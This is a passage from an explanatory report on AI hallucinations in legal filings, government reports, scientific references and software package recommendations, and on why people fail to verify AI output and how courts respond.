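| Real case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later decisions treated a case |
| Argument that harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The Free Law Project has a free tool for looking up legal citations, and developers can use a version that checks every citation in a brief. It compares them with more than 18 million in the organisation's database, CourtListener. The database is incomplete, so a case missing from it may still be real. Liu and colleagues' test of AI checkers included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. A person who finds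 no match should also look elsewhere before concluding that a citation is fake.

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that looking up a citation won't catch a real case cited for the wrong point, and that even a quick skim may miss the error because the case concerns a related area of law. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

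In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put roughly 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve documents from a legal database and have a model answer from them. They ran the test in spring 2024 and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a factual error or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

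Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, accurate answers to about 20%, and wrong answers to the remaining 18% or so.

The errors often came from misreading a real court decision. Judges describe both sides' arguments and lower courts' rulings before giving their own conclusion, and a model can mistake one for another. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. A reader would have had to read the surrounding paragraph to notice the mistake, because the phrase itself does appear in the decision.

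These tools have changed since 2024, so the rates may not apply to current versions, but some people still use the answers without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions filings, reviewed by a federal court in October 2026, whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Correcting only the visible part of an error doesn't help. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

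A case can be real and accurately described but no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI once presented a rule as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. A citator, which shows how later decisions have treated a case, would reveal this within seconds, but the established ones require a paid subscription, which people representing themselves rarely have. A citator also can't check a statement that has no citation. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes based a statement on an overturned case without citing it, so any important statement with no source needs one before it goes into a brief.

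Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief may be correct, and nothing on the page shows that an argument is missing. The model may also lack information about which points the client must not concede. Before reading the draft, a lawyer who knows the case can list those points and the arguments made so far, then check how the draft handles each one. This takes the lawyer only a few minutes, but a stranger would have to read the whole file first.

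AI can help with some of these checks. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and had models look for them. A system using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page references. A different system using Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors. Only 41% of the GPT-5 system's warnings were right, compared with 76% of the Claude system's. For every 100 planted errors, the GPT-5 system would catch about 22 more than the Claude system and raise about 100 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an important brief. False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use, because errors are rarer there than in the test, where half of the excerpts contained one.

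### Reports, scientific references and software

The same mistakes happen when no opponent is checking the sources. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the computer system that enforces welfare rules. Chris Rudge, a legal academic, had noticed that the report cited a book that a colleague of his had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

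The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, but anyone who had used the references to judge them had been misled. Searching a library catalogue for each title would have shown that the book was invented, and searching the judgment would have shown that the quotation was not in it.

Scientific reviewers miss invented references too. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and reported about 100 invented references in about 50 of them. Several reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers mostly assess the methods and results and seldom look up every reference. A program can search a bibliographic index for every title, so that a person only has to check the few it can't find. An invented reference is a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully,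 though it doesn't mean the experiment is wrong.

When a model recommends a software package, confirming that the package exists may not be enough. Packages are pieces of ready-made code that programmers download by name from public collections, and models sometimes recommend ones that don't exist. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting one called "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded an empty package under that name. He reported in 2024 that it had more than 30,000 downloads within about three months. An attacker could have filled it with malicious code. A programmer should also check who published an unfamiliar package, how old it is and whether the official documentation mentions it.

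### Why people skip easy checks

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. About 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and some who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting summaries unchecked. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

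Checking only some answers can be the best policy. A quarter of the participants said they decided which answers to check by how much an error would matter. Others checked when an answer seemed strange. Checking only strange answers catches errors that contradict what the user knows but misses plausible ones, such as invented court cases, which usually look real.

People also become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

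If the same miss rates applied to a model's answers, improving the model would still reduce the number of undetected errors. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer misses 16% of its errors, 16 errors per 1,000 answers get through. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 30%, only three get through. But the reviewer now catches seven errors per 1,000 answers instead of 84, and has to read about 12 times as many answers to find each one, which could lead some reviewers to stop checking.

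People are more likely to miss an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. This problem did not appear when monitoring the engines was their only task. A busy lawyer is more like the pilot with several tasks. Pfefferkorn thinks heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff help to explain why lawyers in small firms skip checks, and the same pressures make AI attractive to them.

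Polished text looks as if somebody has checked it, so each person who handles a model's draft may assume that someone else has looked up the references. A simple remedy is to record beside each citation who opened the source and when.

General warnings have done little to change these habits. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another study, however, describing where a system tended to fail helped people notice errors in three kinds of task. A specific warning such as "Check the page numbers and any quotation" is therefore probably more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

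### Checking passed on to others

NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage case in which opposing counsel discovered that an opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The side that filed it admitted a serious error in its reply but added more fake citations, and its appeal papers eventually contained 23. Someone other than the writer had to search for each one, and confirming that a case doesn't exist takes longer than finding a real one.

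Judges complain that finding erroneous AI citations takes time away from settling disputes. One in Texas wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government. The filings are also getting longer. The president of the Law Society of England and Wales, quoted by Bot Mutiny, contrasts three pages from a lawyer with "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI". Liu and colleagues found that newer models include more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to verify. Checking can therefore take more work overall even if a smaller share of the citations is wrong.

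Courts can make the people who caused this cost pay some of it. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found their fake citations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

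Penalties work less well for people representing themselves. They often don't know that a model can invent a case, and they may not have access to the databases needed to check. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend better guidance and free access to court records. Canada has one free database that covers all its courts, so a tribunal there could reasonably expect a litigant to do a simple search.

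### Losing the skill needed to check

Relying on AI for years could also leave people less able to notice its mistakes. Bot Mutiny quotes the British Supreme Court judge Lord Sales, who considers this a greater long-term danger than the wrong answers.

The most discussed clinical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, and the researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made them less attentive or skilled when working without it.

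Critics replied that other things had changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study was also observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from those examined with it. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which supports the critics. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so workload or a change in patients probably explains at least part of the fall.

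The study also didn't test whether doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's errors. They might lose some skill at searching unaided and still be good at judging what the software marks. A hospital could check for a loss of unaided skill by having doctors do some randomly chosen examinations without AI and comparing their results over time. This would also give them practice for when the software fails.

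### When many people use the same model

Lawyers who all ask the same model about a rule may get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. If they each misremembered the rule instead, they would probably make different mistakes, and some would correct the others.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) found that models often repeat such mistakes. Across 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models, nearly 20% of the recommended packages didn't exist. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten attempts. The models are now old, but the repetition explains why Lanyado's empty package was so popular. Although an attacker couldn't guess one programmer's typing error in advance, they can prompt a widely used model to find a false name that it will give to thousands of programmers.

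Invented material can also spread through trusted databases. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his own, marked not to be cited. UNC Law Library recalls that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both imported the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations. If they had left it there, a lawyer who looked up the case might have found what seemed to be confirmation that it was real.

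### How often people make the same mistakes

People made mistakes with sources long before language models. The checker built by Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had overlooked in briefs filed before 2022. The data are better in medicine, where a review by Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025) estimated that about 17% of the references in journal articles did not fully support the statements citing them, and that about half of these errors were serious.

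Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17% to 33%, but they counted whole answers, which may make several claims, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. If an answer makes three claims, each with an 8% chance of a serious error, there is a 22% chance that at least one is seriously wrong. By this rough comparison, the legal tools of 2024 may have misdescribed their sources about as often as medical authors do.

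Liu and colleagues found that invented sources were rare in court filings before language models, whereas more than 6% of GPT-5.1's citations were invented or had the wrong name attached. When people mistype a citation, they also usually leave enough of it intact for a reader to find the case by name. Before language models, careful readers therefore seldom had to wonder whether a source existed, though they always had reason to check whether an important one supported the claim.
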